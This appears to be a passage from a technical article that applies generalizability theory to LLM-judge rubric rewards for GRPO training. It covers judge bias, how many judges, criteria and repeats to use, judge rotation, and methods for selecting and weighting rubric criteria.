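A bias that all judges share can raise reliability, as the preference for length did in Kishore's simulation. Suppose that every acceptable judge gives the same undeserved bonus to the same rollouts. The universe score then includes the bonus, and its variance goes into p instead of pj:

σ²(p) = σ²(quality) + σ²(shared bias) + 2 × covariance of quality and bias

In the earlier invented example, σ²(p) was 0.040, the error variance was 0.02875 and Eρ² was 0.58. Now add a shared bias with a variance of 0.020 that is unrelated to quality. Eρ² rises to 0.060 / 0.08875, or 0.68. But the squared correlation between reward and quality falls from 0.58 to 0.040 / 0.08875, or 0.45. Removing all the remaining error would raise Eρ² to 1, while the squared correlation with quality would stop at 0.67. (A shared bias in favour of worse answers can instead lower Eρ², because it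 may narrow the differences between universe scores.)

Real judges do share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some pairs were ambiguous even to people, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shared error.

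The evidence on length bias is mixed. Using one instruction for comparing pairs, Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length for all 21 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) instead added harmless padding to answers, and reports a length bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, a stronger judge. Stronger judges may therefore have less length bias, but still some.

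### Necessary but not sufficient

The usual reply is that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. It is necessary because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If a reward's Eρ² is 0.58, its correlation with true quality is at most 0.76, however good the rubric.

The ceiling applies only if the coefficient treats the right sources of variation as error. A KR-20 of 0.52 implies a ceiling of 0.72, but the totals from Zhu's judge correlated with the gold totals at 0.92. These figures don't conflict, because the ceiling is for predicting how an answer would do on a wider set of criteria, and the 0.92 covers only the ten on the checklist. A low KR-20 is therefore no reason to reject a judge if the developer wants to reward only those ten.

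Meeting the minimum is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine human raters, although the raters agreed closely with one another.

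Some questions about a judge still need no gold labels, as the table shows. It extends a similar list by Zhu to training rewards.

| Question | Suitable measure | Gold labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Do rewards depend on the judge, wording or occasion? | Variance components from a study that varies them | No |
| Would other criteria rank the rollouts the same way? | KR-20, or the rollout×criterion component | No |
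| How often do rollouts tie? | Share of tied pairs within a task prompt | No |
| Which criteria does the judge get wrong? | Wrong acceptances and rejections per criterion | Yes |
| Does the judge rank rollouts for one task prompt correctly? | Within-prompt correlation with gold scores | Yes |
| Does a pass mark admit the right answers? | Accuracy against gold verdicts | Yes |
| Do all the judges share a bias? | Comparison with gold scores, or edits with a known effect | Usually |

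Edits with a known effect can replace some human labelling. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that should not affect it and change it after a small edit that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. Constructed answers like Zhu's also come with gold labels, but they may be easier to judge than real rollouts. Landesberg recommends testing judges on answers that are as similar to each other as the ones they will have to rank. For GRPO, this means labelling several rollouts from the same policy for each task prompt.

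## Decision studies: how many judges, criteria and repeats to use

A developer can use a D-study to decide how many judges, criteria and repeats to pay for. The developer takes the variance components from a G-study and calculates Eρ² for every affordable design, including designs nobody has run.

For a fixed number of verdicts per rollout, the variance model gives a shortcut. If J judges each check K criteria once, the number of verdicts is N = J × K. The pcj and e components are divided by N however the developer splits it, so the best split makes σ²(pj)/J + σ²(pc)/K as small as possible. That happens at

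J = √(N × σ²(pj) / σ²(pc))

For 24 verdicts and the invented components used earlier, the formula gives two judges and 12 criteria. This design gives an Eρ² of 0.74, slightly higher than with three judges and eight criteria (0.73) or one judge and 24 criteria (0.71).

The arrangement of conditions matters as well as their number, as in the earlier example with a different judge for each criterion. For a writing test with three tasks and two raters per task, the NCME slides forecast an Eρ² of 0.74 if the same two raters mark all three tasks and 0.76 if each task has its own pair.

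### A worked example with simulated ratings

Kishore works through a whole study on simulated data, from estimating variance components to choosing a design. The numbers therefore illustrate the method and don't describe any real judge. In the simulation, 120 language learners write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models rate each request from 0 to 5, five times under each of four wordings, which makes 7,200 ratings. All the learners respond to the same task, as the rollouts in a GRPO group do.

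The responses' universe scores have a variance of 1.089. Four components change the ranking of responses: response×judge (0.154), response×wording (0.052), the interaction of all three (0.072), and chance (0.108). They total 0.386, so one rating has an Eρ² of 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. Repeats of a single judge and wording agree more closely, at (1.089 + 0.278) / 1.475, or about 0.93, because the first three errors recur on every repeat and so count as signal.

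| Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Calls per response | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Five repeats raise Eρ² only to 0.78, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Using two wordings with each of two judges raises it to 0.88 with four calls. Messing's forecasts for real judges also showed almost no benefit from extra repeats.

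In these designs every judge receives every wording. Kishore's components imply that giving each judge a different wording would be more efficient. If each of four calls used a different judge and a different wording, all four error components would be divided by four, and Eρ² would be 0.92 instead of 0.88. With three calls it would be 0.89, compared with 0.87 for three judges that share one wording. The extra wordings require no extra calls, but the same judge-wording pairs must score every response.

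Rollouts from one policy probably differ less than the work of 120 learners. If the universe scores had half the standard deviation and the errors stayed the same, Eρ² would be 0.41 for a single rating, 0.48 with five repeats, and 0.65 with two wordings and two judges. The choice of design would then matter more than it does in the table.

Extra judges bring a similar benefit with real ratings. Based on the variance components that Song and colleagues estimated for AI raters, using three models instead of one would raise the reliability of ranking students' stories from 0.54 to 0.78, and of ranking their emails from 0.65 to 0.85.

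### What the forecast leaves out

None of these designs would remove the preference for long responses that Kishore built into all three simulated models. The average over four wordings and three judges has an Eρ² of 0.93 but keeps this bias, which accounts for part of the apparent signal. The universe-score variance is 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the simulated human raters. Nearly all of this gap comes from the bonus of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length, which adds about 0.05 to the variance directly and about 0.17 more because longer responses also tended to be better.

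Kishore found the bias by regressing the difference between model and human scores on length. This test can mislead if the models' scores are more spread out than the human scores, because the difference then correlates with anything related to ability. To guard against this, Kishore suggests including the human score in the regression. Telling the judge to ignore length or calibrating its scores against a human-rated sample may reduce the bias, and Kishore advises repeating the whole analysis afterwards.

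Real judges share errors too, which limits the value of a larger panel. Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five of those judges are equivalent to 1.96 on average, and at that correlation no panel could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges it had. The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of three datasets. It was 0.2 percentage points better on one and 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on the others.

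*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, reports a similar figure of about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and at 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family would count as 1.31 effective votes, and two from different families as 1.49. The panel still outperformed every individual judge despite these shared errors.

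A D-study gives no warning of this limit, because it counts errors that all judges share as signal.

Repeating calls to one judge can only bring the result closer to that judge's usual verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a majority vote over a few calls matched the majority over 50 calls. A single call matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three calls and reaching 95% took 11, although on easy questions one call was enough for 90% and three for 95%. A developer could save money by making more calls only when the first few disagree.

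### CyclicJudge and the cost of severity

Severity cancels within a GRPO group, but on a leaderboard it can decide which model wins. Ziyi Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, looked for the cheapest way to remove it. Five models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench ten times each. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10, which gave 4,000 scores for each model's answers. The researchers estimated these variance components:

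| Model that answered | Question | Answer within question | Judge severity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

With one judge and one answer per question, severity accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. It is not the largest component of a single score for any of the five models, but averaging over the benchmark's 80 questions divides the other components by 80 and leaves severity unchanged. The choice of judge therefore affects the ranking. With Qwen as the judge, Qwen tied for first place, although it ranked last when the five judges' scores were averaged.

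Zhu and colleagues compared three ways to use a fixed number of judge calls on each question. All five judges can score every answer, a randomly chosen judge can score each new answer, or the judges can take turns, each scoring a new answer. They call the last method CyclicJudge. The table gives the variance of the benchmark score multiplied by the total number of judge calls. It omits the variance between questions, which is the same for all three.

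| Allocation | Formula | Value for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All five judges on each answer | 5σ²(answer) + σ²(residual) | 2.82 |
| One random judge per answer | σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual) | 2.70 |
| Judges in rotation | σ²(answer) + σ²(residual) | 1.75 |

The proof that rotation is best starts from how Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's severity, as a deviation from the panel's average, so the five deviations add up to zero. In a complete rotation every judge scores equally often, and the deviations cancel. They also cancel if all five judges score every answer, but then the same number of calls covers only a fifth as many answers. Random assignment covers as many answers as rotation, but some judges happen to score more often than others, so the deviations don't fully cancel. Subtracting the formulas shows that rotation improves on having all five judges score every answer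 by 4σ²(answer), and on random assignment by σ²(judge). Neither quantity can be negative, so rotation is never worse. If the number of calls per question is not a multiple of five, the developer shuffles the questions first and then continues the rotation from one question into the next.

The researchers checked the result by drawing 5,000 samples from their data, with five calls per question. Using a single judge gave a different winner than the full panel did in 51% of samples. The rate was 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges on each answer, and 20% with rotation. With 50 calls per question, the rate was 0.2% with rotation but still about 50% with a single judge.

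On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel in about 20% of samples. All three multi-judge methods picked the panel's winner every time, so rotation showed no advantage there. The comparison also treats the panel's average as correct, and rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

### The same data as training rewards

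Zhu and colleagues did not study training, but their components allow a new calculation for it. In a GRPO group, differences between questions cancel, and so does severity if the same judges score every rollout. The signal is the variance between answers to the same question, and the error is the residual divided by the number of judges. For Qwen's answers,

Eρ² with one judge = 0.266 / (0.266 + 1.486) = 0.15

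Eρ² with five judges = 0.266 / (0.266 + 1.486/5) = 0.47

The figures are 0.17 and 0.51 for Llama's answers, and 0.12 and 0.40 for GPT-5.2's. They are zero for Gemini's and Claude's, because the estimated variance between answers is zero.

These are lower bounds because the statistical model has no term for a judge being especially strict about one question. Such strictness would cancel within a group, but here it is included in the residual. This also makes the signal look too small. The researchers estimate the variance between answers by subtracting the residual from the observed differences within each question. The strictness inflates the residual without affecting those differences, so they subtract too much.

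The correction could be large. If half of Qwen's residual came from judges' strictness about particular questions, the remaining error would be 0.743, the variance between answers would be about 0.415, and reliability would be 0.36 with one judge and 0.74 with five. This judge-by-question interaction could be estimated from the data, because each judge scored ten answers to every question, but the published variance components do not include it.

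The best allocation for a benchmark is therefore poorly suited to training. GRPO uses the score of each individual answer, and in this calculation those scores are about three times as reliable with five judges per answer as with one.

### Rotating judges within and between groups

Rotating judges within a group can harm training. Llama gave Qwen's answers an average of 8.39, and Claude gave them 5.99. If Llama scored one rollout and Claude scored the next, the first would get about 2.4 extra points regardless of its quality. The estimated standard deviation of quality among Qwen's answers to a question is about 0.5 points. On a benchmark, the extra points average out over many answers, but within a group they determine which rollouts get positive advantages. Adding the severity component of 0.947 to the error lowers the estimated reliability for Qwen from 0.15 to 0.10.

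Rotating judges between groups avoids this problem. If Llama scores every rollout for one task prompt and Claude scores every rollout for the next, GRPO removes each judge's average severity when it subtracts the group mean. The scores within each group are still as noisy as with a single judge. Over many groups, however, the policy is trained on several judges' scores, so a bias that only one judge has no longer pushes it in the same direction at every step.

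Severity can still be a problem when scores are near the top of the scale. Gemini gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. When it is such a judge's turn to score a group, many rollouts would tie, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation would magnify the few remaining differences.

### How long a rubric should be

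For criteria, the D-study reduces to a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If r is the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria, the reliability of a rubric with K equally weighted criteria is

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

In the variance model, r is the reliability of a single criterion, and the formula follows from dividing the error by K. In the constructed answers of Louis Zhu, the average correlation was 0.098. Ten criteria therefore give 0.98 / 1.882, or 0.52, which matches the measured KR-20. Solving for K gives the length needed for a target:

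K = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

| Criteria | Reliability at r = 0.098 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.68 |
| 37 | 0.80 |
| 83 | 0.90 |

Few rubrics have 37 criteria, let alone 83. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues averaged 7.5 per question.

The number of criteria required also depends on how much the rollouts differ. In Zhu's simulation, reaching 0.80 with a perfect judge would take about 15 criteria at the widest spread of answers (0.8) and about 300 at a spread of 0.2. A developer whose rollouts are very similar can't realistically reach 0.80 by writing more criteria. If the rubric is the whole target, though, the criteria are fixed and this calculation doesn't apply.

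The formula assumes that the new criteria are as informative as the old ones, which they may not be. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the group mean removes its effect. A paraphrase of an existing criterion raises the average correlation, and therefore the calculated reliability, but covers nothing new.

Adding criteria unrelated to the rest can make the total score less reliable. Suppose a developer adds ten criteria, on matters such as formatting, that correlate neither with Zhu's ten nor with one another. The total's reliability as a measure of the quality behind the original ten would fall from 0.52 to 0.34. That is acceptable only if the developer also wants to reward what the new criteria measure.

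Adding criteria also doesn't reduce the error from a judge's general preference for a rollout. With one judge and the invented components, Eρ² could not exceed 0.80, however many criteria the rubric had. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to data from a single judge, would instead predict a value close to 1 for a long rubric, because the judge's preference raises the correlation between criteria. A misreading that affects many verdicts from one call inflates the prediction in the same way.

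When some criteria distinguish rollouts much better than others, the average correlation is a poor summary. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that coefficient alpha then understates reliability, and recommends McDonald's omega, which estimates how strongly each criterion reflects the quality they all measure. A developer could use those estimates to decide which criteria to use as well as how many.

### A G-study for a training reward

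A useful study needs rollouts sampled from the policy in groups, as in training, and at least two conditions of every facet that the developer wants to generalize over. Crossing all the facets is the cleanest design, but with 50 task prompts, eight rollouts per prompt, eight criteria, five judges, six wordings and two calls, it would take 192,000 verdicts. Three smaller studies could estimate the main variance components with 34,560 verdicts in total.

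| Study | Task prompts | Rollouts | Criteria per rubric | Judges | Wordings | Calls | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and criteria | 50 | 400 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Wordings and repeats | 10 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 15,360 |
| Second rubric | 10 | 80 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3,200 |

The five judges should come from different model families and include the one the developer plans to use in training. The study of wordings and repeats uses only two of these judges, so it would give a rough estimate of how the effect of wording varies between judges. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that all the wordings express the same rubric.

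The second rubric is included because the rubric's writer is also a facet. If one model writes all the criteria, they may all omit the same aspect of a good answer, and no analysis of those criteria would reveal the omission. A different model should write an independent rubric for ten of the task prompts. The correlation between the two sets of rewards within each group then shows how much the ranking depends on the writer.

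All these verdicts measure only consistency, so the developer should also have people label some of the groups to check how accurate the judges are and whether they favor longer responses.

The number of judges limits what the study can establish. For a facet's main effect, such as severity, the standard error of the estimated variance is at least roughly

variance × √(2 / (number of conditions − 1))

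With three conditions, the standard error of a variance estimate is as large as the variance itself. It falls to 71% of the variance with five conditions and 47% with ten. In Louis Zhu's simulated study of three wordings, the true wording variance was 0.175 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183.

GRPO removes these main effects. The study would measure the rollout×judge interaction much more precisely, but only for its own five judges. A simple check is to leave out each judge in turn and repeat the D-study. If the best design changes, the data aren't enough to choose a design. To measure the uncertainty from sampling task prompts, the developer should resample whole prompts, because the rollouts for one prompt share a rubric.

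The results will also go out of date as the policy changes. The variance between answers is likely to shrink if training makes them more alike. The MT-Bench data provide weak evidence of this, although they compare models, not stages of training. The variance of the five-judge average among answers to the same question was about 0.56 for Qwen and at most 0.17 for Claude. Some of that difference may come from scores near the top of the scale.

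Between studies, a developer can estimate the current reliability from the ordinary training log:

Eρ² ≈ 1 − σ²(δ) / average variance of rewards within a group

The variance within each group should be calculated with n − 1 here. In the invented example, the error variance is 0.029 and the expected variance within a group is 0.069, so Eρ² is 1 − 0.029/0.069 = 0.58. If the expected variance within a group fell to 0.045 and the error variance stayed the same, Eρ² would be 0.36. In practice the error variance will change somewhat too, because yes-no verdicts vary less between calls when nearly every rollout meets a criterion. The developer should therefore repeat the study of judges and criteria on new rollouts at several stages of training, and sooner if the variance within groups changes sharply.

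A hosted judge may also change without notice. Kishore advises recording the judge's version and keeping its raw outputs. If the developer also regularly rescores the same old rollouts, a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

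## Experiments on choosing and weighting rubric criteria

A D-study treats criteria as interchangeable, so it can help a developer decide how many to write, but not which ones to keep or how to weight them. Several methods published in 2026 use the verdicts to select and weight criteria.

### What determines a criterion's influence

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a criterion affects a rollout's advantage only if the rollout's verdict differs from the group's average verdict:

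contribution = (w / W) × (verdict − share of rollouts that meet the criterion) / SD of rewards

Here w is the criterion's assigned weight, W is the total weight of the rubric, and SD is the standard deviation within the group. If every rollout gets the same verdict, the contribution is zero, however large w is. Otherwise, the criterion's effective weight, meaning its share of the variance in the group's rewards, is

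effective weight = (w / W) × SD of its verdicts × its correlation with the reward / SD of rewards

The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1. For the four acidosis rollouts they are:

| Criterion | Met by | Assigned weight | Correlation with reward | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A, B, C | 18.9% | 0.42 | 17.9% |
| 150 dose | A, B, D | 18.9% | 0.54 | 22.7% |
| Why partial | A, D | 13.2% | 0.44 | 15.0% |
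| Steps | A, B, C | 13.2% | 0.42 | 12.5% |
| Patient's data | A, B, C | 13.2% | 0.42 | 12.5% |
| Base deficit | none | 5.7% | – | 0% |
| Warning | A, D | 17.0% | 0.44 | 19.3% |

The formula and the 150 dose have the same assigned weight, and three of the four rollouts meet each. The dose has a larger effective weight because the rollouts that meet it have higher rewards on average. An effective weight can be negative if the rollouts that meet a criterion have lower rewards on average than those that don't.

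The criteria for the formula, the steps and the patient's data received identical verdicts, so in this group they act as a single criterion worth 2.4 of the 5.3 points. D loses all 2.4 points for one omission, the calculation.

Many criteria have no influence because every rollout in a group gets the same verdict on them. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of rollouts for 1,300 task prompts from two policies before rubric training. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every rollout in a group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Human-assigned weights were essentially unrelated to how much the verdicts varied. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports unanimous verdicts on 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the policy and dataset.

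When the reward is a single weighted sum, keeping the unanimous criteria wastes only judge calls. Deleting them would multiply all the differences between rewards by the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel that factor, so the advantages would stay the same. To get more information from a rubric, a developer has to write criteria on which rollouts differ, or change the relative weights of the criteria that already vary.

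### Splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) rewrite the criteria in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A language model drafts a rubric after reading the task prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. A filter then drops any criterion that favours answers by the small Llama 3 8B over answers by GPT-4o, on the assumption that GPT-4o's are better. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The cycle ends after 15 rejected proposals, and by then the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

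The filters follow from a bound on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. Each criterion casts a vote, and its edge μ is how far the vote leans towards the better answer on average. The rest of the vote is noise with standard deviation σ. If K equally weighted criteria have the same edge and noise, and their noise has correlation ρ, the bound simplifies to

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ × K(μ/σ)² / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

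A misaligned criterion has a negative edge and weakens the total. Correlated noise also weakens it by increasing the denominator, the same term that limits a panel of judges with shared errors. If μ/σ is 0.3 and the noise is independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.73 with seven criteria and 0.41 with twenty. If the noise has a correlation of 0.2, the bound with twenty criteria is 0.83, and adding more cannot lower it below 0.80. The true error rates may be much lower than these bounds.

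Removing near-duplicate criteria reduces ρ, but some correlation remains, so Shen and colleagues also adjust the weights. Their "whitened" weights come from the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which they estimate without labels. Two criteria that always agree would each get a weight of 0.71, for a total of 1.41 instead of the 2 they would get under equal weighting. Without labels, the method can't distinguish criteria that share an error from criteria that agree because both detect real quality, so it reduces the weight of both.

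The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better answer using different rubrics. JudgeBench here consists of 350 difficult pairs, and PPE records human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the task prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
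| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement over the worst rubric came from showing the rubric's writer some sample answers. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, not much more than the standard error of about 2.4 points for 350 pairs. They added 6.5 points on PPE, where the evidence is stronger because it has 10,200 pairs. The choice of sample answers mattered more than the weights. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy on JudgeBench with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%.

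Shen and colleagues then trained two small policies on 4,000 everyday chatbot requests, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. With whitened weights, the training reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. Comparing these percentages is misleading because each method measures reward with its own rubric, and a rubric designed so that few answers meet each criterion starts with low scores, which can then rise by a larger percentage. Scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence. The policies trained with whitened weights had the highest overall scores on BiGGen Bench, a general test of chatbot skills, and did best on the hard part of HealthBench. Some of this lead may come from the training method, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a rubric that spreads rewards more widely also produces larger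 advantages.

### Weights that follow the rollouts

Tyagi and colleagues leave the criteria alone and adjust their weights during training. Their method, POW3R, sorts criteria into categories such as completeness and truthfulness, and gives every category the same share of the reward. Within a category, it multiplies each assigned weight by

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (SD of the criterion's verdicts / average SD in its category)

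and keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factors change gradually, moving a fifth of the way towards their new values after each pass through the data.

Unanimous criteria can matter here because the category shares are fixed. Suppose a category has four equally weighted criteria, and the rollouts differ on only one. That criterion's share of the category's weight would rise from 25% to about 43%, so the category would have more influence on the advantages.

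The researchers trained three policies on HealthBench and three on questions about images, and averaged three runs for each result. A stronger judge than the one used in training scored the finished policies. POW3R beat fixed weights in all six comparisons, by a modest 1.6 to 3.1 points. Giving the categories equal shares accounted for 0.8 to 1.7 points of that gain, and the changing weights accounted for 0.8 to 2.2.

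In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar method called DIVA, which weights checklist items by how well they separate the candidate answers. They report that it improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, by 11.8%.

### Rewards from item response theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the weighted sum altogether. Its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), uses the kind of exam model that Choi and colleagues applied to judges, with the criteria as the exam questions. The probability that a rollout of quality z meets a criterion is

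P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good rollouts from bad ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the task prompt and the text of the criterion, and new verdicts update the network during training.

The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a rollout's verdicts, given a prior that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero. Suppose two criteria have the same assigned weight and a discrimination of 1, but their difficulties are 0 and 2. One rollout meets only the easier criterion, and another meets only the harder one. A weighted sum gives them the same reward, but with a prior standard deviation of 1, RRT gives the first a quality of 0.43 and the second 0.62. RRT doesn't use the assigned weights in this calculation, so its reward reflects evidence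 of overall quality, not how much the rubric's writer cared about each criterion.

The same model can choose which criteria to judge. The Fisher information of a criterion measures how much its verdict is expected to reveal about z:

information = a² × φ(a(z − b))² / (P(1 − P))

where φ is the normal density. It is highest when P is 0.5. A criterion that rollouts meet 99% of the time provides about 11% as much information as an equally discriminating one that they meet half the time. RRT judges the most informative criterion for the group, updates its estimates of the rollouts' qualities, and repeats until it reaches the limit on the number of criteria.

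With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of criteria met across four datasets was 1.7 points higher with RRT than with ordinary GRPO. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between task prompts but not between runs. The 1.7-point difference could therefore be partly due to chance, and the results for the other policies make a general advantage doubtful.

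The reduction in judging is more convincing. With half the criteria, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. On two datasets, this cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%. Much of the benefit did not depend on careful selection, since RRT with a random half of the criteria scored only about half a point lower than RRT with selected criteria.

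### When variation is judge error

Generalizability theory makes it easy to see a problem with giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary more: the variance includes the judge's errors. If every rollout meets a criterion but the judge rejects a random fifth of them, the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. POW3R and DIVA would increase the weight of this criterion even though all of its variation is judge error.

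The RRT paper tested this on stored rollouts by reversing verdicts on 30% of the criteria, then measuring how similar the resulting advantages were to those from the original verdicts. A similarity of 1 means that the errors changed nothing. At an error level of 0.20, the average similarity over the four datasets was 0.41 for a plain count of criteria met, 0.36 for POW3R, 0.30 for DIVA, and 0.46 for a version of RRT fitted separately to each rubric. RRT did slightly worse than the plain count when random errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was too lenient towards long answers.

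A developer can reduce the problem by judging a sample of rollouts twice. Chance errors in separate calls are independent, so the covariance between the two sets of verdicts estimates how much the verdicts would vary without those errors. If the two sets come from different judges, the covariance also excludes stable errors that only one judge makes. Weights based on this covariance would favour criteria on which rollouts really differ, except where both judges make the same mistake.

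### One quality or many

RRT assumes that all criteria measure one quality and that, once this quality is known, the verdicts are independent. The variance model lets a developer count a rollout's strengths on particular criteria (pc) as either error or signal, but RRT always treats them as chance variation around z. This suits a rubric whose criteria sample a general quality, but not one that lists separate requirements.

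The acidosis rollouts fit the assumption badly. D gives the safe dose and the warning but omits the calculation, while C does the opposite on all three. A single number can't describe both rollouts, and a doctor would want to know how they differ.

In the researchers' own data, the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The rest was mostly between criteria with similar wording. This supports the assumption that one quality accounts for most of the agreement between criteria, but that agreement was limited. When the researchers predicted a verdict from a rollout's other verdicts, they ranked a rollout that met the criterion above one that did not 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple average of the other verdicts did equally well, so estimating difficulty and discrimination did not improve this ranking.

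Another of their tests comes close to measuring the criterion facet on real training rollouts. They split each rubric randomly in half and compared how the two halves ranked the rollouts. With ordinary weighted sums, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.12 and 0.27. If the rewards were roughly normal, this would imply a reliability of about 0.3 to 0.6 for the full rubric, treating its criteria as random. With RRT, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.28. The largest gain was on the dataset where weighted sums did worst, partly because they left many rollouts tied.

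### Requirements that every rollout already meets

A safety or accuracy requirement that every rollout meets looks useless by all of these statistics. Suppose all the acidosis rollouts warned about overcorrection. Deleting the warning from the rubric would not change any advantages, so a method based only on current verdicts would have no reason to keep it. But if a later rollout replaced the warning with an interpretation of the base deficit, it would gain 0.3 points under the shortened rubric instead of losing 0.6 under the original. Training could therefore remove a behaviour the policy already had before training.

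Finished rubrics show some evidence of this weakness. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the splitting and filtering method with equal weights on nine sets of answer pairs. On average, it scored 2.0 points higher than rubrics that a model wrote directly from the task prompt, but on safety pairs its accuracy was 80.9%, against 89.9% for the direct rubrics. The sample answers may all have been safe, leaving little reason to write criteria about safety. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and another method that looks for differences between good answers scored 88.4% on the same pairs.

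The simplest solution is to keep judging criteria that every rollout meets. Such a criterion has no influence until a rollout fails it. POW3R works this way, and because its factors stay between 0.67 and 1.5, no criterion can lose more than about 55% of its weight relative to another in the same category. RRT with the full rubric also keeps every criterion, and it treats a failure on an easy one as strong evidence of low quality when the rollout does well on the rest. RRT is more likely to miss a new failure when it judges only half the rubric, because it tends to skip the criteria that every rollout meets. The network was also frozen in the half-budget experiments, so it could not learn that a requirement had become harder for the policy. A rare safety failure would barely change an average over all criteria.

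Developers can also protect certain requirements with a fixed weight. *QUBRIC* (2026) adds two separate scores, one for global criteria such as safety and factuality and one for criteria specific to the task prompt:

reward = α × (weighted share of global criteria met) + β × (weighted share of specific criteria met)

Changes to the specific criteria can't reduce α. But the two scores are added, so good performance elsewhere can still offset a rollout's safety failure.

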